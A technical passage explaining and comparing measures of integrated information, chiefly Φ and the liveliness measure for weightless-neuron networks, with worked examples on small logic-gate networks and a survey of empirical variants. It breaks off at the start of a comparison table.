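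The comparison with seizures is weaker. The simulated networks have a Φ of zero because all elements fire at once. Some seizures involve excessive firing, but absence seizures, which briefly interrupt consciousness, do not. *Decreased but diverse activity of cortical and thalamic neurons* (McCafferty, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2023) describes absence seizures in rats trained to respond to a tone. The rats responded 88% of the time between seizures and 0.4% during them. After a brief initial peak, neurons in the cortex and thalamus fired less than usual overall, but more rhythmically. The 2026 paper *Midline thalamic neurons show early hypersynchrony during absence seizures in mouse models*, which covers 26 brain structures, also reports modest changes in firing rate but a marked rise in synchrony. If any of the 2008 examples resembles an absence seizure, it is probably the bistable network.

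The result for the simulated network applies to the cerebellum only if the cerebellum is as modular as that network. *Consciousness and complexity* describes the cerebellum as a large number of small zones that process separate streams of input with little interaction, but adds that recordings have yet to confirm this difference from the cortex. *The complexity of the stream of consciousness* reports that activity in the cerebellum varies somewhat with the level of consciousness. This variation could reflect signals arriving from elsewhere, so it doesn't show that the cerebellum contributes to consciousness. The 2014 paper *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* repeats the modular example with a revised definition and six gates, and again the modules have higher values than the whole. The result therefore doesn't depend on the details of the 2008 formula, though it still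 concerns only a few logic gates.

Some of the conclusions hold for networks of any size because they were derived rather than found by simulation. Adding elements will not raise Φ in a parity network or remove the bottleneck in a tree. The peak at intermediate firing rates and the advantage of irregular wiring have no such derivation, and Balduzzi and Tononi say it is unclear how far their findings would extend to larger networks.

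One study of very large networks suggests that Φ depends strongly on network size. In *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit*, Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018) calculated a simplified Φ, based on effects instead of causes, for infinitely large networks in which all connections within a region have the same strength. Φ stayed finite for most connection strengths and grew without limit only near critical points, where the network is about to switch from disordered to collective activity. They conclude that it may be more useful to study how Φ grows in different parts of the brain than to rely on its values in small systems. Because their version has no normalisation, the minimum partition always isolates a single unit, and the 2008 measure might grow differently in the same networks.

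## Liveliness: how it is defined and calculated

Liveliness is calculated one connection at a time, which avoids the slow search through groups and partitions that state-based Φ requires. A connection is lively if reversing its signal, while all other signals stay the same, would change the next output of the neuron it leads to. For example, if an AND gate has inputs from B and C, the connection from B is lively whenever C is firing. If C is silent, the gate will be silent whatever B does, so the connection from B isn't lively.

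### From stability to integration

The idea dates from 1973, when Aleksander, in *Random Logic Nets*, and Aleksander and Atlas, in another paper, used liveliness to study networks with random wiring and random rules. Fairhurst (1973), in *The Dynamics of Learning in some Digital Networks*, describes the basic unit of similar networks, a stored-logic circuit that was already on sale. It was essentially a memory chip that held one output for each pattern of inputs, as a weightless neuron's table does.

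In *Metabolic stability and epigenesis in randomly constructed genetic nets* (1969), Kauffman modelled genes as elements that switch each other on and off, and suggested that such random networks are very stable if two or three other genes directly affect each gene. After a disturbance, an ordered network usually returns to its previous cycle of states. In a chaotic network, almost any disturbance leads to a different long-term pattern, and the cycles grow exponentially longer as the network gets larger (Moreira, 2005).

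Liveliness shows how far a disturbance spreads in one step. If we reverse one neuron's output, the number of other outputs that change at the next step is the number of lively connections leaving that neuron. In a random rule, reversing one input changes the output half of the time. With two inputs per neuron, each neuron therefore has an average of one lively incoming connection, so a single disturbance causes one more on average. With one input per neuron, disturbances tend to die out. With three, the average is 1.5, so disturbances should tend to spread, which fits Kauffman's suggestion less well.

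The early work averaged liveliness over all states of a network. Shmulevich and Kauffman later related the behaviour of random networks to the "average influence" of their inputs, which is much the same quantity. An average is useful for predicting stability, but it hides differences between states. In the network of three AND gates, each connection is lively in half of the eight states, so three of the six are lively on average. Three elements that copy each other in a ring also average three lively connections, but they have three in every state, while the AND network has from none to six depending on the state.

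Between 2009 and 2011, Gamez and Aleksander developed liveliness into a measure of integration for a single state. Their 2009 experiments with faces show why they needed one. The software for Φ was unfinished, and the factorial growth of the calculation severely limited its use, so Aleksander and Gamez could only speculate about the integration of their 98 by 98 layers. They thought the layer with random connections would probably form one complex with smaller complexes of higher Φ inside it. They expected local connections to favour small complexes with roughly the same borders as the patches of different faces.

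### Connections, neurons and clusters

These definitions follow the manual for SpikeStream, which includes a "Liveliness Analyzer" as well as the program for Φ. They build up in three stages.

The liveliness of a connection is the probability that, given the network's current state, the connection will influence its target neuron's next output. In a deterministic network, this probability is always 0 or 1.

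The liveliness of a neuron is the sum of the liveliness of its incoming connections. The manual describes this sum as the amount of information the neuron integrates at that time step. SpikeStream displays neuron liveliness as a heat map. By default, the top of the colour scale is the highest neuron liveliness in the analysis, so users have to set a common maximum before comparing maps from different networks.

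Neurons that lively connections join together form a cluster. If the n neurons of a cluster have a total liveliness of λ, the liveliness of the cluster is

λ × (λ / n²)

The largest possible total is n², which requires every neuron to have a fully lively connection from every neuron in the cluster, including itself. The second factor is therefore the cluster's total as a fraction of this maximum.

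Without the second factor, a large cluster with few connections could score as high as a small one in which every element affects every other. For example, a ring of 100 elements, in which each copies the one before it, has 100 lively connections. A network of ten parity elements that each take input from all ten also has 100, because reversing any input of a parity element reverses its output. With the second factor, the ring scores 100 × 100/10,000 = 1, and the parity network scores 100 × 100/100 = 100.

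The formula also equals (λ/n)², the square of the average liveliness per neuron, so the number of neurons affects the score only if it changes that average. A ring of copying elements scores 1 at any size. A parity network with all connections scores n², although its Φ is always 1 bit. Liveliness is based on counts of connections weighted by probability and is not measured in bits, so a score of 4 does not correspond to a Φ of 4.

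### When a neuron's output is random

The manual defines the liveliness of a connection only in words, but a formula that fits the definition compares two probabilities of firing:

|P(target fires, given its current inputs) − P(target fires, given the same inputs with this one reversed)|

For a deterministic neuron, both probabilities are 0 or 1, and so is the difference. A weightless neuron can also have a firing probability of 1/2, when its table has no stored output for the input pattern. If only one of the current and altered patterns has a stored output, the liveliness of the connection is 1/2.

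In the two-input AND gate from the description of weightless neurons, removing the entries for 01 and 10 makes the response to these patterns random. The gate always fires when both inputs are firing. Reversing either input produces 01 or 10, which lowers the probability of firing from 1 to 1/2. Each connection therefore has a liveliness of 1/2, and the neuron has a total liveliness of 1.

| Current inputs | Neuron's liveliness, complete table | Neuron's liveliness, two entries removed |
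|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 or 01 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 |

Removing the entries lowers liveliness when both inputs are firing but raises it when both are silent, because a single reversed input now makes the neuron fire half the time. The average over the four input patterns is 1 in either case.

If both the current and the altered patterns are unknown, the formula gives zero, because the neuron fires at random either way and the input has no influence on it. A program that instead drew two random outputs and compared them would find a difference half the time, giving a liveliness of 1/2 even for a neuron that had never learned anything. The phrase "will influence" seems to rule out this method, but anyone who programs the calculation has to choose a method.

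Contradictory training also creates unknown patterns. Aleksander and Gamez write that a neuron transmits no information for a pattern on which its training was contradictory, and cannot take part in integration at that moment. Under the formula above, its liveliness can still be above zero, because reversing one input may produce a known pattern.

SpikeStream lets the user change the generalisation setting for the analysis, which can change the result considerably. Suppose a neuron with three inputs has learned to stay silent for 000 and to fire for 111. If it requires an exact match, reversing any input of 000 gives an unknown pattern, so each connection has a liveliness of 1/2 and the neuron's total is 1.5. If it allows one difference, it treats 100, 010 and 001 like 000. Reversing any one input then leaves it silent, so its liveliness is zero. For the input 100, the same change in setting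 raises the neuron's liveliness from 0.5 to 2.

### The procedure

For one state of a network, the calculation has the following steps:

1. For each neuron, look up the probability that it will fire at the next step, given its current inputs.
2. For each connection, reverse its signal, leave the other inputs as they are, and look up the probability again. The absolute difference is the liveliness of the connection.
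3. Add up the values of each neuron's incoming connections.
4. Start with any neuron and add every neuron that a lively connection joins to the group, in either direction, until there are no more to add. The group is a cluster. Repeat this for the remaining neurons, ignoring those without any lively connection.
5. For each cluster, square the total liveliness and divide it by the square of the number of neurons.

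The Liveliness Analyzer accepts only weightless neurons, but the same steps would work for any element whose probability of firing is known for each input pattern.

### The three AND gates

In the network of three AND gates, each connection is lively when the target's other input is firing.

In state 111, all six connections are lively because turning off any gate would turn off the other two at the next step. Each gate has a liveliness of 2, so the total is 6 and the cluster scores 36/9 = 4. This is the highest possible score for three neurons without self-connections.

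In state 110, the connections from A to B and from B to A aren't lively, because C, the other input to both gates, is silent. The other four connections are lively, because A and B would fire if C were firing, and C will fire only because A and B are both firing. A, B and C have values of 1, 1 and 2, and the cluster scores 16/9, or about 1.78.

In state 001, the only lively connections are from A to B and from B to A. If A were firing, B would fire at the next step, because C is firing too. Reversing C's state would change nothing, since A and B are silent. The cluster therefore contains only A and B, and scores 4/4 = 1.

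| State | Lively connections | Liveliness of A, B, C | Cluster | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | none | 0, 0, 0 | none | 0 |
| 001 | A→B, B→A | 1, 1, 0 | A, B | 1 |
| 110 | C→A, C→B, A→C, B→C | 1, 1, 2 | A, B, C | 1.78 |
| 111 | all six | 2, 2, 2 | A, B, C | 4 |

The scores for the other states follow by symmetry. If the network starts in 110, its liveliness falls from 1.78 to 1 and then to 0 as it passes through 001 to 000. State 110 has a liveliness score even though no previous state could have caused it and its effective information is undefined, because liveliness concerns the next state, while Φ concerns the previous one.

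In state 001, C is the only gate firing. The connections between A and B would not be lively without it, even though C does not belong to the cluster. Calculating Φ for A and B would replace C's signals with noise, but liveliness uses the signals C is actually sending. A cluster's liveliness score can therefore depend on neurons outside it.

In state 000 nothing is lively, because no single change would make a gate fire. Switching on both A and B would make C fire at the next step, but liveliness doesn't capture effects that need more than one change. It also doesn't capture an element's contribution when the other active elements are enough to produce the same effect. In the majority network, each of four elements fires if at least three were firing at the previous step. When all four are firing, silencing one has no effect on the next step, so every connection has a liveliness of zero,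 even though the elements keep each other firing.

### Small changes and abrupt ones

Noise changes liveliness gradually as long as the clusters stay the same. If each AND gate gives the wrong output one time in a hundred, reversing an input that matters switches the gate's probability of firing between 0.99 and 0.01. The liveliness of each lively connection is then 0.98, and state 111 scores 3.84 instead of 4. The same noise makes Φ jump from 1 bit to almost 3 bits.

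But liveliness can change abruptly when a cluster gains a neuron. Suppose a fourth neuron receives a connection from gate A, and the network is in state 111. If the connection has no influence, the three gates score 4. If its liveliness is 0.01, the fourth neuron joins the cluster, which raises the total from 6 to 6.01 and n from 3 to 4, so the score falls to about 2.26. A minimum liveliness for joining a cluster wouldn't solve this, because the score would then jump at that threshold.

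The fourth neuron joins the cluster even if nothing depends on its output, because the definition of a cluster does not require influence in both directions. In one of their examples, Balduzzi and Tononi added three elements that copy the gates. A connection to a copying element is always lively, so each copy joins its gate's cluster. In state 001, A, B and their copies form one cluster, which scores 1, and C and its copy form another, which scores 1/4. In state 111, all six elements form one cluster with a total of 9 and a score of 81/36 = 2.25, while the gates without their copies score 4. The copies lower the average because each has only one input.

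### Why the calculation is fast

The liveliness of a connection depends only on the rule of the neuron it leads to and that neuron's current inputs. The program doesn't have to consider possible previous states or divide the network into parts. A neuron with k inputs requires k + 1 lookups, one for the current inputs and one with each input reversed in turn. Twenty neurons with five inputs each need 120 lookups, while a search for Φ in a network of that size covers 1.7 billion bipartitions.

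In one version of the layer of 9,604 neurons trained on faces, each neuron had 32 connections, which gives about 307,000 connections and 317,000 lookups. Each lookup compares the input with at most four stored patterns, one for each portrait, which is trivial for a computer. Finding the clusters adds little work, because the program can follow each lively connection just once.

If the number of connections per neuron is fixed, the work grows in proportion to the number of neurons. If every neuron receives input from every other, a network of n neurons has about n² connections, so doubling the number of neurons quadruples the work. Averaging over all states, as in 1973, can take much more work. A neuron with 32 inputs has 4.3 billion possible input patterns, so computing its exact average takes billions of lookups.

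Liveliness avoids this work by not searching for a weak link, so the clusters it finds may not be integrated in the sense of the 2008 measure. Suppose two separate groups of three AND gates are all firing, and we add a connection from a gate in the first group to a gate in the second, making the receiving gate an AND gate with three inputs. The new connection is lively, so the six gates form one cluster with a total of 13 and a score of 169/36, or about 4.69, which is higher than the 4 that each group scores by itself. But each group's current state implies that all its gates were firing one step earlier, whatever noise replaces the new connection. Cutting that connection therefore loses no information, and Φ for the six gates is zero.

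## State-based Φ and liveliness compared

In 2011, Gamez and Aleksander ran liveliness and state-based Φ algorithms on small networks of weightless neurons to test whether they give similar results and how much faster liveliness is. They concluded that liveliness approximates Φ reasonably well only in networks with certain topologies, but scales much better.

Liveliness scales better because it needs a few lookups per neuron, while Φ needs a search over groups and partitions. The claim about accuracy is harder to interpret. A liveliness score is not in bits, so it cannot match a value of Φ directly. At best, the two measures can pick out the same groups of neurons, or rank networks and states in the same order. Accuracy here means closeness to Φ, so a perfect substitute would also reproduce Φ's faults, such as its sudden jumps.

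### The test networks

SpikeStream comes with three sets of test networks, all made of weightless neurons. One set contains four-neuron networks named for their wiring and function. Each network comes with all 16 possible firing patterns, so a user can run both analysers on every state. Another set contains networks from Balduzzi and Tononi's 2008 paper, each with only the one firing pattern that the paper describes.

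The manual explicitly links only the remaining set to the comparison. It calls this set "a selection of 12 neuron networks", which could mean 12 networks or networks of 12 neurons. Both readings are possible, because a search over bipartitions is still manageable with 12 neurons, at about 120 million terms per state.

One of the four-neuron networks is named "A<->B; A->C; C<->D. XOR". A and B are connected in both directions, as are C and D, and A also sends a signal to C. An XOR neuron with a single input copies it, so A and B copy each other and D copies C. C fires if exactly one of A and D was firing.

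Reversing any signal in this network changes the neuron that receives it, so all five connections are lively in every state. The four neurons form one cluster, which scores 25/16, or about 1.56. The pair A and B would score 1 on its own, as would the trio A, C and D.

Φ ranks these groups the other way round. With independent noise and the full search over partitions, the values are again the same in all 16 states:

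| Group | Φ (bits) | Liveliness score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2 | 1 |
| A, C, D | 2 | 1 |
| C, D | 1 | 1 |
| All four neurons | 1 | 1.56 |

A and B determine each other's past completely, whatever C and D do. The minimum information partition of the whole network separates A and B from C and D, which cuts only the connection from A to C and loses 1 bit. The two groups with 2 bits are therefore the main complexes, and they share neuron A. Liveliness correctly shows that all four neurons are connected, but it is highest for the group with the lowest Φ.

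### Looking back and looking forward

Φ concerns the causes of the current state, and liveliness concerns its effects on the next state. In some networks, this difference only shifts one measure by a time step relative to the other.

Φ and liveliness move in opposite directions for Balduzzi and Tononi's element that fires only if all eight of its inputs were firing one step earlier. Suppose the eight inputs fire while the element is silent. All eight connections are then lively, and the nine elements have a liveliness of (8/9)², or 0.79. Φ is almost zero because the element's silence rules out only one of the 256 possible input patterns. One step later, the element fires and the inputs fall silent. Φ rises to 8 bits because all eight inputs must have been firing, but liveliness drops to zero because no single input could now make the element fire again.

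The same happens in Balduzzi and Tononi's four-element counter, in which an element flips if all the elements below it were firing. As the counter goes from 6 to 9, the values are:

| Count | Φ (bits) | Highest liveliness score of any cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.19 | 3.06 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 6.25 |
| 8 | 4 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 0.19 | 2.78 |

In state 7, the three lower elements are all firing and the top one is about to flip. Silencing any of the three would prevent this, so every connection in the network is lively. In state 8, the top element has just flipped, which is strong evidence about the previous state. Over the full cycle, liveliness peaks at 7 and 15, and Φ peaks at 8 and 0. Liveliness is lowest in the states where Φ is highest, but the peaks coincide if Φ is compared with the liveliness of the previous state.

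So a comparison should allow for the delay, but Φ and liveliness can still disagree. The network of three AND gates has two states that it never leaves by itself, 000 and 111. Once it settles into either, its previous, current and next states are the same, so shifting liveliness by a step changes nothing. Φ is 1 bit in both states, but liveliness is 0 in 000 and 4 in 111.

The effective information of the whole network helps to explain this:

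| State | Effective information (bits) | Φ (bits) | Liveliness | Φ with 1% errors | Liveliness with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 001 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.68 | 0.96 |
| 111 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.995 | 3.84 |

Liveliness and effective information are both lowest in state 000, and neither is lower in 111 than in 001. Φ falls back to 1 bit in state 111 because, unlike liveliness, it leaves out what the parts can determine on their own.

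The last two columns show that whether liveliness approximates Φ well for this network depends on a small error rate and on which partitions the search includes. If each gate gives the wrong output 1% of the time, the undivided network becomes the minimum information partition in all these states, so Φ equals effective information and ranks the states in the same order as liveliness. At the same error rate, a search over bipartitions alone gives 1.47 bits for 001 and 1.05 for 111, which still differs from the order given by liveliness.

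Even with gate errors and the full search, Φ and liveliness agree only for the states that perfect gates can enter. State 110, which now occurs through gate errors, has a liveliness of 1.71, compared with 0.96 for state 001. But 110 has only 1.31 bits of effective information, so its Φ must be less than half that of 001.

### What liveliness misses by not cutting

Φ depends on the weakest link between the parts of a network, but liveliness does not. If a lively connection joins two clusters of the same size and average liveliness, the combined network always scores higher on liveliness than either cluster alone, because the connection adds a little to an average that would otherwise stay the same.

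For example, take two parity networks of k elements each, in which every element receives input from all k elements of its own network. Each network scores k². Now let one element of the second network also receive a signal from one element of the first. The total liveliness is 2k² + 1, spread over 2k elements, so the score is

((2k² + 1) / 2k)² = k² + 1 + 1/(4k²)

With ten elements in each network, the liveliness score rises from 100 for either network alone to just over 101 for both together. Φ is 1 bit for the combined network, however large k is, because separating the two networks loses only information about the past state of the element that sends the signal. Each parity network also has a Φ of 1 bit by itself, so Φ shows no gain from joining them. The search for Φ also identifies the division between the two networks, which the liveliness score does not reveal.

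Liveliness also counts influences that duplicate each other. In a parity network, one element's output shows whether an odd number of elements were firing, and the other outputs repeat it. A network of ten such elements has 100 lively connections but specifies only one bit about its past. In a ring of ten elements that each copy the one before, every element specifies something different. The ring has twice the parity network's Φ (2 bits rather than 1) but one hundredth of its liveliness.

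Adding a redundant element can move the two measures in opposite directions. If Balduzzi and Tononi's feedforward tree has 15 elements, all firing, and its gates are two-input AND gates, all 14 connections are lively. Liveliness is then (14/15)², or 0.87, and Φ is 1 bit. If we add a second top gate with the same two inputs as the first, the tree has 16 elements and 16 lively connections, so liveliness rises to 1, but Φ falls to zero.

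Φ and liveliness also scale differently with size. A cluster's liveliness score is the square of its average liveliness per neuron, so if no neuron has more than k inputs, the score cannot exceed k². Φ has no such limit. In an n × n lattice of XOR gates, most gates have four neighbours and those at the edge have fewer. All 4n(n − 1) connections are lively, so the lattice scores 16(1 − 1/n)². Going from 10 × 10 gates to 1,000 × 1,000 raises Φ from 10 bits to 1,000 bits, but the liveliness score only from 12.96 to 15.97.

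| Network | Φ (bits) | Liveliness score |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate couples | 0 (2 for each couple) | 1 for each couple |
| Parity network, 10 elements | 1 | 100 |
| Ring of 10 copying elements | 2 | 1 |
| XOR lattice, 10 × 10 | 10 | 12.96 |
| XOR lattice, 1,000 × 1,000 | 1,000 | 15.97 |
| AND tree, 15 elements, all firing | 1 | 0.87 |
| The same tree with a duplicate top gate | 0 | 1 |
| AND tree, silent | 0.3 | 0 |
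| Majority network, four elements, all firing | 0.79 | 0 |
| Modular network, silent | 0.7 (1.2 for each module) | 0 |

Both measures clearly succeed in the first row. Nothing passes between the two couples, so Φ is zero for the whole, and no lively connection could wrongly merge them into one cluster.

In the last three rows, liveliness is zero although Φ is not. An element in the modular network needs two spikes to fire, so when everything is silent, no single change has any effect. Φ is calculated over every possible previous state, including those with many elements firing, and the network's current silence rules some of these out. A liveliness of zero therefore doesn't show that a network is unintegrated by the 2008 measure.

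These cases are all simple, and some are extreme, so they do not contradict the finding that liveliness works for some topologies. They suggest that the measures are most likely to agree when neurons have few inputs, no neuron duplicates another, the network does not consist of parts joined by a weak link, and single changes matter in most states.

Agreement on small networks is also weak evidence of agreement on large ones. Researchers can check liveliness against Φ only on networks small enough to compute Φ, which Gamez puts at up to about 20 elements. The layers that Aleksander and Gamez trained on portraits have 9,604 neurons. In the parity networks and the lattices, the gap between the measures widens with size, so tests on small networks would understate the gap on large ones.

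### Using liveliness as a first pass

A program that calculates Φ only within the clusters found by liveliness, to save time, can miss complexes when it analyses a single state. It would skip the three silent AND gates, which have no lively connections but a Φ of 1 bit. In state 001, it would search only A and B and miss the main complex, which contains all three gates.

A safe version has to cover every pattern of inputs instead of only the current one. If a connection isn't lively under any pattern, it never affects its target and can be ignored. If the remaining connections leave the network in separate pieces, no group that spans two pieces can have a Φ above zero, so a program can search each piece separately without missing a complex. For a network of 20 elements that splits into two pieces of ten, this reduces the bipartition search from about 48 trillion terms to 10 million.

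This is closer to the 1973 version of liveliness, which averaged over all states, than to the later version for single states. The number of lookups doubles with each additional input to a neuron, so the method only suits sparsely connected networks. It also saves no computation if the network stays in one piece, and inspecting the wiring will often reveal separate pieces anyway. Unlike inspection, liveliness can find connections that are present in the wiring but never make a difference.

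The single-state version is still useful for its original purpose, tracing where a small disturbance would spread at the next step. It can also help in choosing which states of a network to calculate Φ for in full, as long as one allows for the delay and checks some low-scoring states too. In the counter, for example, the high score at 7 would be a reason to calculate Φ for the state that follows it. But liveliness scores are of little use for comparing Φ between networks with different sizes or rules.

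No independent group appears to have retested liveliness since 2011. Gamez mentioned it in 2014 as one of several alternatives to Φ, but reported no new results. Φ has also changed since 2008. In *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019) compared a newer version of Φ with several measures that need less computation. A close match with the 2008 version would therefore no longer be enough to show that a substitute is accurate.

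Researchers have also used other fast substitutes for Φ. *The Evolution of Neuroplasticity and the Effect on Integrated Information* follows simulated creatures, called animats, over hundreds of generations. Computing a newer version of Φ took about 24 hours for one animat at one moment, and the study needed hundreds of such values in each of hundreds of repeated runs. Even a million values would have taken a single computer more than 2,700 years. The study instead used Φ-atomic, a measure that does not search through partitions. Its computing time grows with the square of the number of elements, as liveliness's does when every neuron is connected to every other.

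## Measures averaged over all states or estimated from recordings

State-based Φ and liveliness assign a value to each state of a network, and computing either one requires knowing the network's rules. Researchers who have only a recording of a brain don't know its rules and can't set its state. Those comparing two networks often want a single number for each network. Several other measures therefore describe how a network typically behaves.

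Averaging is simple for the three AND gates. If all eight previous states are equally likely, four lead to 000, which generates 1 bit of effective information, and the other four lead to states that generate 3 bits. The average is 2 bits, which is not the value of any single state. It equals the mutual information between the previous and the current state, or how much each reveals about the other on average. For two variables X and Y, the formula is

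I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of both together.

The average depends heavily on how the states are weighted. If each gate gives the wrong output one time in ten, the average is 1.12 bits when all states are weighted equally, but only 0.11 bits when they are weighted by how often they occur. The second average is lower because the noisy gates, running by themselves, spend 96% of the time in states where at most one gate is firing. These states all have the same effect on the next step, so the current state gives little information about which of them came before. Measures that work on recordings also weight states by how often they occur.

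### Neural complexity

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman proposed neural complexity in 1994. It depends only on which outputs occur together at the same moment. One takes a subset of k elements, calculates its mutual information with the rest of the network, and averages over all subsets of that size. Neural complexity is the sum of these averages for every size up to half the network:

C_N = Σ ⟨I(Xᵏ; X − Xᵏ)⟩, for k = 1 to n/2

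Neural complexity is zero for independent elements. Four elements that always have the same output, 0 or 1 with equal probability, score 2 bits, because every subset shares 1 bit with the rest. But two separate pairs, each made of two identical elements, score 2.33 bits. The mutual information is zero between the two pairs but 2 bits across divisions that split both pairs, and averaging hides this difference. Neural complexity can therefore be higher for a network in two disconnected parts than for one whose elements all behave identically. It also can't distinguish two elements that influence each other from two that share an input.

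### The 2003 Φ

Tononi and Sporns's 2003 measure addresses both problems by using interventions and looking for the weakest division. The effect of part A on part B is the mutual information between B's response and the maximum-entropy noise that replaces A's outputs. Adding the effect in the other direction gives

EI(A↔B) = I(A^Hmax; B) + I(B^Hmax; A)

Tononi points out that if this sum is zero for some bipartition, the elements form at least two causally independent groups. Otherwise, Φ is the sum across the minimum bipartition, with the same normalisation as in the 2008 measure.

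Under the 2003 definition, two elements that copy each other have a Φ of 2 bits, 1 bit in each direction, whatever state they are in. This Φ therefore measures capacity. Barrett and Seth consider it infeasible to measure in real systems of any size, because the experimenter would have to disturb every subset repeatedly and reversibly.

A proof about a very simple Hopfield-type network of n neurons counts against the measure. Each neuron outputs +1 if its internal value is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. The signal of neuron j has weight 2ʲ, and every neuron takes the sum of all weighted signals as its next internal value. With three neurons, the sum is ±2 ±4 ±8. The last neuron's signal outweighs all the others combined, so after two steps every neuron has the value 14 or −14, depending only on whether the last neuron's initial value was negative.

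Replacing the outputs of k neurons with random signals gives 2ᵏ possible combinations. Each produces a different sum because the weights work like place values in a binary number. Any neuron on the other side of the bipartition receives this sum and so reveals all k signals. The effect is k bits in this direction and n − k bits in the other. Every bipartition gives n bits, so Φ is n bits.

A network of a thousand such neurons would have a Φ of 1,000 bits, although it only settles into one of two states, which a single neuron selects. If Φ is the amount of consciousness, one could make a trivial network as conscious as one likes.

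The high value comes from describing each neuron by its internal value, although the neuron transmits only the sign of that value. If we describe the same network by its outputs, all the neurons on one side of a bipartition respond alike, with +1 or −1. The effect is then at most 1 bit in each direction, so Φ is at most 2 bits for any n. State-based Φ counts only outputs, which avoids the problem. Its average here is at most 1 bit because the network is homogeneous. But Tononi's rule of using the description with the highest Φ would select the description by internal values, which gives n bits.

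Continuous variables are also a problem for the 2003 Φ. It is infinite for two oscillators that lock into the same rhythm, because they share a phase that can be specified to any number of decimal places.

### Replacing imposed states with observed ones

Measures for recordings still use a cut, but they are computed from the states that actually occur. *Information integration in large brain networks* describes the common intuition as measuring how much less information a network would carry over time if its parts had to develop independently.

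Barrett and Seth's empirical Φ answers this by subtraction. Let X₀ be the network's past state and X₁ its state some number of steps later. For two parts M¹ and M², the loss is

φ = I(X₀; X₁) − I(M¹₀; M¹₁) − I(M²₀; M²₁)

The normalisation and the choice of the minimum bipartition follow the 2008 measure. With uniform weights and shared noise, the average relative entropy from the 2008 definition equals this difference. For single states, subtraction and relative entropy can give different results, as in the AND gate example.

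Because empirical Φ uses only observed probabilities, it works for continuous variables and for systems with memory. It is especially easy to calculate for variables with a Gaussian (normal) distribution:

I(X₀; X₁) = ½ log₂ [det Σ(X₁) / det Σ(X₁|X₀)]

The covariance matrix Σ(X₁) contains the variance of each variable and the covariance of each pair. Its determinant, det, measures their overall spread. Σ(X₁|X₀) describes the spread that remains once the past is known. For non-Gaussian distributions, Barrett and Seth offer autoregressive Φ, which uses the prediction errors of a linear regression in place of the remaining spread. It is still easy to compute for such data, but it captures only what a linear regression can predict. For Gaussian data, the two measures are identical.

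The user also chooses the time lag between X₀ and X₁. *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings* uses a simulated pair of signals that influence each other after ten steps to test the effect of the time scale. It reports that integrated information identifies the time scale of the interaction. With real data, nobody knows the delay beforehand, and there may be several delays.

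Barrett and Seth first tested empirical Φ on networks of eight elements with independent noise. It was 0.032 nats for a one-way chain, 0.065 for a one-way ring and 0.128 for a two-way ring. Splitting the chain in two requires cutting only one connection, while splitting the one-way ring requires cutting two. Adding a few long-range shortcuts to the two-way ring hardly changed its value, and a homogeneous network with every possible connection had a value of only 0.080.

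They then used a genetic algorithm to search for better wiring. When each element had two inputs of fixed strength, the best network reached 0.250, about twice the value of the two-way ring. On their extension of the 2008 measure to continuous variables, the same network scored 0.125 and the ring 0.131. Which of two networks ranks as more integrated can therefore depend on whether the measure uses observed or imposed states.

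### How Φ becomes negative

A network of two elements is enough to show that subtraction can give negative values for averages as well as for single states. At each step, each element takes the value 0.4 × (sum of both elements' previous values) plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. The two noise terms have correlation c, for instance because part of the noise comes from a common source.

For the whole network, the ratio of the determinants is 1/0.36 whatever c is, so the past reveals ½ log₂ (1/0.36), or 0.74 bits, about the present. For one element alone, the correlation between its previous and current values is

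ρ = 10(1 + c) / (17 + 8c)

and its past reveals −½ log₂ (1 − ρ²) bits about its present. Without shared noise, ρ is 0.59 and each element has 0.31 bits. Empirical Φ is therefore 0.74 − 0.61, or 0.12 bits after rounding.

Φ becomes negative once c exceeds about 0.15. With c = 0.5, each element has 0.51 bits and Φ is −0.29 bits. As c approaches 1, the two elements become copies of each other, so either one predicts the network's future as well as both together. Subtracting the information in each element then removes the same 0.74 bits twice, and Φ approaches −0.74 bits.

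Φ can be negative even without shared noise. If the noise is independent and the coupling is 0.49 instead of 0.4, the elements affect each other so strongly that their values are nearly the same, and Φ is −0.84 bits. Stronger connections can therefore lower Φ, even though it is supposed to detect them.

*Measuring Integrated Information* suggests interpreting empirical Φ as net synergy, meaning the information the parts provide only together minus the information they provide redundantly. A positive value then shows that the whole predicts better than its parts do separately. A negative value shows that redundancy exceeds synergy, but the system may still be integrated.

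### Alternatives to subtraction

Stochastic interaction is never negative. It measures how much more uncertain the past becomes when one considers each part alone:

φ̃ = H(M¹₀|M¹₁) + H(M²₀|M²₁) − H(X₀|X₁)

H(X₀|X₁) is the entropy of the past that remains once the present is known. For a system whose statistics stay constant, stochastic interaction equals Barrett and Seth's φ plus the mutual information between the parts at the same moment. This extra term prevents negative values, but it also counts correlations that no connection caused. If the two elements have no connections but a noise correlation of 0.9, their stochastic interaction is still 1.2 bits.

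The decoder-based measure Φ*, from Oizumi and colleagues, treats the present state as a coded message about the past. The ideal decoder uses the network's true probabilities and extracts all the mutual information. A mismatched decoder assumes that each part depends only on its own past, and extracts a smaller amount, I*. The measure is the difference:

Φ* = I(X₀; X₁) − I*

Geometric integrated information, Φ_G, compares the true distribution p over past and present with the closest distribution q that a network without connections between the parts could produce:

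Φ_G = min D(p‖q), where q(Mⁱ₁|X₀) = q(Mⁱ₁|Mⁱ₀) for each part

The condition requires each part's present to depend only on its own past. The parts may still receive correlated noise, so two unconnected elements have a Φ_G of zero. Except in special cases, one has to find q by numerical search.

Integrated synergy, ψ, is a measure that Griffith proposed. It subtracts everything the parts reveal about the network's next state without being combined. Information theory has no agreed way to count what two parts reveal redundantly, so ψ depends on a choice of definition. For Gaussian variables, *Measuring Integrated Information* uses a simple one and subtracts only what the best-informed part reveals:

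ψ = I(X₀; X₁) − max I(Mᵏ₀; X₁)

Causal density measures how much one element's past helps to predict another when the past of everything else is already known, averaged over all ordered pairs of elements. It involves no minimum partition. In a network of two elements, the effect of A on B is I(A₀; B₁|B₀).

The two-element example separates these measures clearly (all values in bits):

| Measure | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
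|---|---|---|---|
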